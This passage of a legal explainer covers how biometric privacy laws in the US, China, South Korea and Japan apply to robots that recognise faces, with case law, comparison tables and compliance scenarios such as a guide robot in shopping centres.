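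A pedestrian who passes a delivery robot would have the same trouble. Breidinger and Schain can at least show when a robot came to them, which may be one reason the Chicago lawsuits have customers as named plaintiffs.

Amazon's argument about state laws may be harder to overcome. Virginia has no equivalent of BIPA, and a court might be reluctant to create one from laws on consumer fraud and computer crime. If the court agrees with Amazon, people in many states will have little chance of suing over a robot that scans them without permission.

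Asking for deletion is also difficult. US Senator Ed Markey's office said that, under Ring's system, a delivery driver might have to send separate requests to hundreds or thousands of households. Cleaners and delivery workers who visit many homes that have robots could have the same problem if each robot kept its own gallery of faces.

### Who possesses data that stays on the device?

Familiar Faces runs on Amazon's servers, so Amazon would struggle to deny holding the data. The maker of a robot that stores face templates on the robot itself might be able to deny holding them, based on *G.T. v. Samsung*.

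Samsung installs an app on its phones that scans the owner's photographs for faces, computes a template of each one and groups pictures of the same person. The plaintiffs said that users couldn't turn this off and that Samsung had "complete and exclusive control" over the data, but they conceded that the templates were stored on the phones. In 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung. According to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), a company must have some control over biometric data to possess or collect it, and writing the software that produces the data is not enough.

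The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the judges only assumed that the templates were biometric data, so that question remains open in the Chicago lawsuits.

A federal judge in Illinois had earlier ruled the other way in a similar lawsuit against Apple, letting it continue after the plaintiffs alleged the same "complete and exclusive control", according to Biometric Update's *Court rules Apple possesses users biometric data privacy suit goes ahead*. The Samsung decision now carries more weight in the state's federal courts.

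For robots, the result probably depends on who runs the machine:

| Robot | Who probably possesses the templates under the Samsung ruling |
| --- | --- |
| A household robot that keeps templates on board | The household, not the maker |
| A household robot that copies templates to the maker's cloud | The maker, and perhaps the household too |
| A hotel's robot that keeps templates on board | The hotel |
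| A delivery robot run by the company that owns it | The company, wherever it stores them |

Local processing can therefore protect a robot's maker from BIPA without protecting its operator. It gives Coco and Serve no defence if they run the robots themselves. It would help Sony only if aibo's backups contain no face data, which the company has not made clear.

A company also has to keep its promise to store data locally. Owners of eufy security cameras sued the maker, Anker, alleging that it misrepresented how it stored and encrypted their data. In January 2024, a judge let some of their BIPA and consumer protection claims continue (Inside Class Actions, *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping BIPA Claims Involving Home Security Products*, 2024).

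Robots may test the Samsung ruling further, because many of them stay in regular contact with their makers. Someone could argue that a maker that can log in remotely and read the gallery controls it, even if the maker never does so. A case about cameras in Hyundai's cars raises a similar issue. At a hearing in February 2026, Seventh Circuit judges doubted that Hyundai controlled the data, but one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to decide the question (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*).

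### Other states and the federal children's rule

Texas, Washington and Colorado also regulate biometric data, but their biometric laws leave enforcement to public officials:

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, 2008 | Written notice and a written release before collection | Anyone whose rights a company violates |
| Texas, 2009 | Notice and consent before capture for a commercial purpose | The state attorney general |
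| Washington, 2017 | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use before enrolment in a database | The state attorney general |
| Colorado, since July 2025 | Consent before collection, and a written policy on retention | The attorney general and district attorneys |
| Federal children's privacy rule | A parent's consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13 | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |

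The Texas law covers a "record" of face geometry, so it raises much the same question as the Chicago lawsuits. It doesn't require written consent, but the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition. That settlement may explain why Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Texas, even though individuals can't sue under the state's biometric law.

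Washington's 2017 law is less strict about robots that meet strangers. It applies to enrolling people in a database, so it probably doesn't cover a template that the robot discards after a search. Its definition of a biometric identifier also doesn't mention face geometry. But Washington's newer health privacy law covers biometric data more broadly, and people can sue under that one.

Colorado's definition covers data that "can be processed" to identify someone uniquely, so a company couldn't avoid it simply by saying that it doesn't identify anyone. The company could still argue that its measurements are too coarse to identify a person uniquely.

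Some cities go further. Portland, Oregon, bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, so a hotel there could not use a robot that recognizes enrolled guests by their faces and greets them, even if they had all signed a release.

The federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act matters most for toys and companion robots. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission revised the rule's definition of personal information to include face templates. A company that makes a connected robot for children must therefore get a parent's consent before it collects a child's template through its online service. If the template never leaves the robot, the company may not be "collecting" it under the rule, which gives makers another reason to process faces on the device. The rule doesn't protect adult visitors whose faces the robot learns.

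## What the law requires in China, Japan and South Korea

Many of the robots described so far, such as Unitree's G1 and GROOVE X's LOVOT, come from East Asia. China, South Korea and Japan also regulate some matters that European and American law leaves open. China specifies where a device must store face data. South Korea has a separate rule for cameras that move around in public, and is creating a procedure for developers who want to train AI on unblurred video. Japan passed a law in July 2026 that makes face data a separate legal category.

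### China's rule on storage

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect on 1 June 2025. They cover verification and identification, but not robots that only detect faces. They apply to face recognition within mainland China, so Unitree doesn't have to follow their rules on where to store face data for a robot it sells to a hotel in Madrid.

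Article 8 requires operators to keep face information inside the device that recognises people and not send it out over the internet. The exceptions are when another law or regulation provides otherwise, or when the person gives separate consent. An operator that wants to upload templates should therefore ask for consent to the upload specifically, and not rely on a general agreement to face recognition.

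A robot that computes and stores its face templates on board complies easily, while a cloud design like Ring's would need each person's separate consent. DEVI, the Sri Lankan receptionist robot, is a harder case because it keeps its face database on a local computer. The data never crosses the internet, but it counts as stored on the device only if a regulator treats the robot and the computer as one device.

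The measures define face information as biometric information about the facial features of an identifiable person. This definition clearly covers an enrolled template. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary camera frame that the robot sends to a remote language model, so a cautious operator would crop out or blur faces first.

Since local storage doesn't prevent theft or hacking, Article 14 also requires measures such as encryption, access controls and intrusion detection.

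The measures don't apply to research and development or to training algorithms. Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who edited the English translation call this a loophole. A company that trains a face recognition network on pictures of shoppers could avoid the storage rule, although China's general Personal Information Protection Law would still apply.

### A robot in a Chinese shopping centre

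If a shopping centre in Chengdu wanted a robot to recognise returning customers and recommend shops to them, the biggest obstacle would be Article 13. It allows face recognition equipment in public places only where it is necessary for public security, and recommending shops is not a security purpose.

The centre could argue that a mobile robot isn't "installed", but the measures define a face recognition device as any terminal that uses the technology to tell people apart, which fits the robot well. Its better argument is that Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows other uses of data from such equipment with each person's separate consent. But that provision concerns how an operator uses the data, and the equipment itself must still be there for public security. The centre would therefore be taking a legal risk even if every enrolled customer had agreed.

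The same article bans face recognition equipment from private areas such as hotel guest rooms and public toilets. A hotel delivery robot that recognises faces should therefore stop at the guest room door.

人民日报's *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a newspaper article about the new measures, describes a Chinese home-renovation company that secretly used face recognition cameras in its shops to recognise returning customers. The company could tell which branches a customer had visited, how often, and how they had haggled. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said this clearly broke the rule that companies must inform people and get their consent. The shopping centre's robot would collect much the same information, so its operator would need to tell visitors that it recognises them and what it records.

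Before it processes anyone's face, the centre must tell them:

- who is responsible and how to contact them
- why and how it processes face information, and how long it keeps it
- why this is necessary and how it could affect them
- how they can exercise their rights.

The notice must be prominent, easy to understand and in line with national accessibility rules for older and disabled people. If the centre relies on consent, that consent must be separate, voluntary and easy to withdraw. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must give it.

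Under Article 10, face recognition must not be the only means of identity verification if another method would do the job, and people who refuse it must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. The measures define identity verification as a one-to-one comparison. The duty therefore covers a robot that checks a customer's face before handing over her parcel but, read literally, not one that searches a gallery to see who is approaching. The centre should offer a card or code in both cases, because Article 4 requires the method that affects people least.

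It must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts, however few people it enrols, whereas the GDPR requires one only where the risk is likely to be high. The Chinese assessment covers whether the processing is lawful and necessary, what harm a leak could do and whether the safeguards match the risk. The centre must keep the report and its processing records for at least three years, and must do a new assessment if the purpose changes or a major security incident occurs.

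Large collections bring another duty. Once an organisation stores the face information of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file details with the cyberspace authority at provincial level or above. If the robot enrols $n$ new people a day and keeps each template for $T$ days, it eventually stores about $nT$ people, so the duty applies when

$$nT\geq 100{,}000$$

If the centre enrolled 50 volunteers a day and kept each person's face data for one year, it would hold data on 18,250 people and would not have to file. If it instead ran PAL Robotics' software with its default settings and saved the gallery permanently, the robot would also enrol strangers. At 2,000 new faces a day, it would reach the 100,000-person threshold in 50 days.

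The filing duty falls on the organisation, not on each robot. A chain with 50 shopping centres and 2,500 enrolled customers in each would hold 125,000 enrolments and probably have to file. Some customers might be enrolled at more than one centre, but the chain could find this out only by comparing the centres' galleries, which the storage rule makes hard to bring together.

### South Korea's rule for cameras that move

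South Korea's privacy regulator (개인정보보호위원회) was already considering service robots in 2023. Its press release on AI policy, *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다*, names them alongside self-driving cars as devices that collect data in ways people don't expect.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, available in English and Korean as KLRI's *개인정보 보호법* (2011), treats fixed and mobile cameras differently. A business can put a fixed camera in a public place only for a short list of purposes, or in certain cases where the camera stores nothing. The listed purposes include preventing crime, managing building safety and directing traffic, but not marketing.

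In March 2023, lawmakers added Article 25-2, which covers cameras that someone wears, carries or mounts on a movable object. The law firm Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024) lists robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and body cameras among these devices. It reports that in October 2024 the regulator issued a guideline with eight principles for operators of such devices.

A business may film people in public with a mobile camera if it has an ordinary legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs their rights. It may also film if it makes the filming obvious and the person doesn't object, as long as the filming stays within reasonable limits and is unlikely to infringe their rights unduly. A robot can therefore film in places and for purposes that are forbidden to a fixed camera. Article 25-2 also doesn't extend the ban on recording sound with fixed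 cameras to mobile ones, although other Korean laws restrict recording conversations.

The operator must make it clear that the device is filming. The decree, as given in Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, allows a light, sound, signboard, written notice, announcement or equivalent that people can easily recognise. Where the method of filming makes this difficult, as with a drone, the operator may give notice on the regulator's website instead. This exception is very unlikely to cover a robot on the ground.

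A small light might fail the decree's test even if it is on its list, because many passers-by don't notice the robot. Combining the light with a sign at the entrance would be safer.

The right to object raises a practical problem. Suppose a woman tells a patrol robot not to film her. The robot can blur her for as long as it tracks her, but when it returns ten minutes later it won't know that she refused. To remember her refusal it would need to recognise her, perhaps by computing a template of her face even though she had objected. The robot could avoid this by blurring everyone whose face it doesn't need.

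Robots also may not film people inside places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms, except in certain rescues. A robot that cleans public toilets would have to use a sensor that takes no pictures or work when the room is empty.

Households are mostly outside these rules, because Article 25-2 applies only to filming for work purposes.

### Recognition needs more than silence

A person who doesn't object to a camera hasn't necessarily agreed to face recognition. In *AI웨어러블 기기의 확산과 법적 쟁점*, a briefing on smart glasses and similar devices, the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) explains that a picture of a face is ordinary personal information. If software uses the picture to generate features that identify a particular person, those features are sensitive information, and a company generally needs separate consent to process them under Article 23.

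A robot in Korea could therefore film a crowd that had noticed its light and not objected, but it couldn't lawfully search the crowd for enrolled customers on the same basis. Deleting the strangers' templates immediately probably wouldn't help, because the Act's definition of processing includes generating information as well as storing it. The EDPB reaches a similar conclusion about strangers in Europe.

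When the operator asks for consent, it has to explain what it collects, why and for how long, and whether refusing has any disadvantage. It can't withhold a service because someone refuses to give more information than the service needs. For children under 14, it needs a parent's or guardian's consent and must check that the adult gave it.

Korean law also protects personal data more firmly when a robot company is sold than the American privacy notices described earlier do. Anyone who takes over a business and its personal data may use the data only for its original purpose, so the buyer of a company that makes learning robots couldn't simply use a child's records to develop new products.

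### Unblurred video for training

Robot developers in South Korea have complained that they must train on blurred pictures. An unnamed developer says in 이 (2026), *AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제… 글로벌 경쟁 뒤처진다*, a newspaper report from July, that care and guide robots need to learn from eyebrows, the corners of the mouth and the direction of people's gaze, but that developers may use only blurred video and altered voices. A special rule allowing self-driving car developers to use original video took effect on 18 June, according to 정 (2026), *자율주행 AI 원본 데이터 활용 열린다…18일부터 특례 시행*.

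The developer's argument is reasonable for robots that read people's expressions, but weaker for a robot that only has to lead someone to a shop. Companies had already obtained exceptions for some robots through South Korea's regulatory sandbox, which temporarily suspends particular rules so that companies can test a product. On 6 May 2026, the government allowed unblurred video for delivery robots to make their driving safer. In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, the patent attorney 권 (2026) objects that the pedestrians in such experiments never applied to take part. He wants tests to cover data limits, access controls and retention periods as seriously as the technology's performance.

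Sandbox permissions last two years by default and four at most. On 20 August 2026, the National Assembly passed an amendment creating a more permanent route (방, 2026, *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*). A developer will be able to use lawfully collected personal data to develop AI if anonymised or pseudonymised data isn't good enough, the project meets a public or social need, and the developer adds stronger safeguards. Each project needs the regulator's approval, with a time limit of 30 days if it is the first of its kind and 15 days if it resembles an earlier one. High-risk projects, such as those that use sensitive information, need a risk assessment first.

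The amendment takes effect six months after its promulgation, so it can't apply before late February 2027. Because the permission covers "lawfully collected" data, it might extend to video of a shopper who walked past a robot's light without objecting. Developers will have to disclose their use of the permission in their privacy policies, but few shoppers are likely to read them.

### Japan's current law and the 2026 amendment

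Japan has so far been more permissive about a shop's own use of face recognition. *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), a paper by the country's privacy regulator (個人情報保護委員会), summarises when the current law requires consent. A company generally needs consent to collect especially sensitive information, such as someone's creed, medical history or criminal record, and to give personal data to a third party. A face template counts as personal information but not as especially sensitive, so a shop can usually compute one without consent if it specifies its purpose and makes that purpose known.

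The government's advice on cameras fills some of the gap. IoT推進コンソーシアム's *カメラ画像利活用ガイドブック* (2022), issued with two ministries, was first published in 2017 and is now in its third version. Since 2018 it has covered the analysis of repeat visitors, which is almost exactly what a guide robot with face recognition would do. The guidebook asks businesses to give notice before they start using cameras and again where people are filmed. It is guidance, so a shop that ignores it doesn't automatically break the law.

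Japan's parliament passed the amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information on 10 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) says it eases restrictions on data for AI and strengthens protection against misuse. According to the security specialist Yoshida (2026), in *改正個人情報保護法に備える*, the government promulgated the law on 17 July and must bring most of it into force within two years, so by July 2028. Some provisions on penalties take effect on 17 January 2027.

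The amendment creates a category called "specified biometric personal information", which includes data on facial features. The regulator proposed that companies make public certain facts about how they handle such data. People could make a company stop using their face data more easily than under the current law, which generally expects them to show a reason such as misuse. Companies could no longer pass face data to others simply because the person has not objected. None of these changes would require a shop to get consent before scanning a face.

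The regulator proposed that companies send notices and consent requests about children under 16 to a parent or guardian. It also wanted to make it easier to stop a company from using a child's data. The maker of a family robot sold in Japan might then need a guardian's consent to share a 15-year-old's face template, while Chinese and Korean law would accept the teenager's own consent.

Under the amendment, a robot maker that stores or processes data for a shop may use that data only for the work the shop has given it, so it couldn't train its own software on the shop's video. But a new exception will let companies share personal data without consent to produce statistics or AI models that no longer correspond to particular people. The companies must publish who is involved and what they are developing, agree in writing to use the data for nothing else, and delete whatever they no longer need.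 The exception could cover a navigation model but not a gallery of face templates, because each template is meant to correspond to a particular person.

In October, the regulator was still working out the orders and rules that will fill in such details. Enforcement may matter more than the wording. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), law professor Katsuya Uga said the regulator had hardly ever ordered a company to comply and had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. The amendment makes orders easier to issue and introduces financial surcharges for the first time. According to Yoshida, the surcharges don't cover poor security, so a shop wouldn't pay one simply because hackers stole its robot's gallery.

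### A guide robot that recognises returning visitors

Suppose an operator wants to use the same guide robot in shopping centres in all three countries. Visitors can enrol so that the robot remembers their favourite shops.

| | China | South Korea | Japan, before the amendment takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator must show | A clear sign and a full notice about the face recognition | A light, sound, sign or announcement that the robot is filming | The purpose of the recognition; the guidebook also asks for notices near the camera |
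| What it must ask | Separate consent to recognition | Separate consent to recognition, but not to filming if nobody objects | Usually nothing for its own use, but consent before giving data to a third party |
| What it must store locally | Face information, unless the person separately agrees to its transmission or a law provides otherwise | Nothing in particular, but sending data abroad needs a legal ground such as separate consent | Nothing in particular |
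| When it must delete a template | After the shortest period the purpose requires | Without delay once the purpose is fulfilled, and in a way that prevents recovery | It must try to delete it promptly once it has no further need for it |

If the robot looks up every face it sees, its operator has a serious legal problem in China and South Korea, because the operator can't get separate consent from strangers. In Japan, the operator can generally go ahead if it has made its purpose known. In South Korea, the operator could avoid the problem with a robot that waits for a visitor to press a button, signals that it is filming and ignores anyone standing behind the visitor. In China, the button would solve the consent problem, but equipment in public places would still have to serve public security. The operator there might do better to give visitors a card or a code on their phones instead.

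South Korea doesn't require on-device processing, but it does require operators to have a policy explaining how they store video. Prighter's *Policy on Operation and Management of Fixed Visual Data Processing Devices* lists what a camera policy must contain, including who may see the recordings, how long the operator keeps them and where. The decree was written for fixed cameras, but Article 25-2 also requires a policy for mobile ones. A visitor in Seoul should therefore be able to find out where a robot's video is stored, unlike the travellers who met airport robots in the United States.

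None of the three countries sets a maximum number of days for keeping a template. If visitors enrol to get recommendations, the operator could reasonably delete the template of anyone who hasn't come back for a year, and tell visitors this when they enrol. In South Korea it would also have to delete the visitor's list of favourite shops, since the law there covers all personal information that has served its purpose. If a visitor withdraws her consent, the operator should delete her data without waiting for the year to end.
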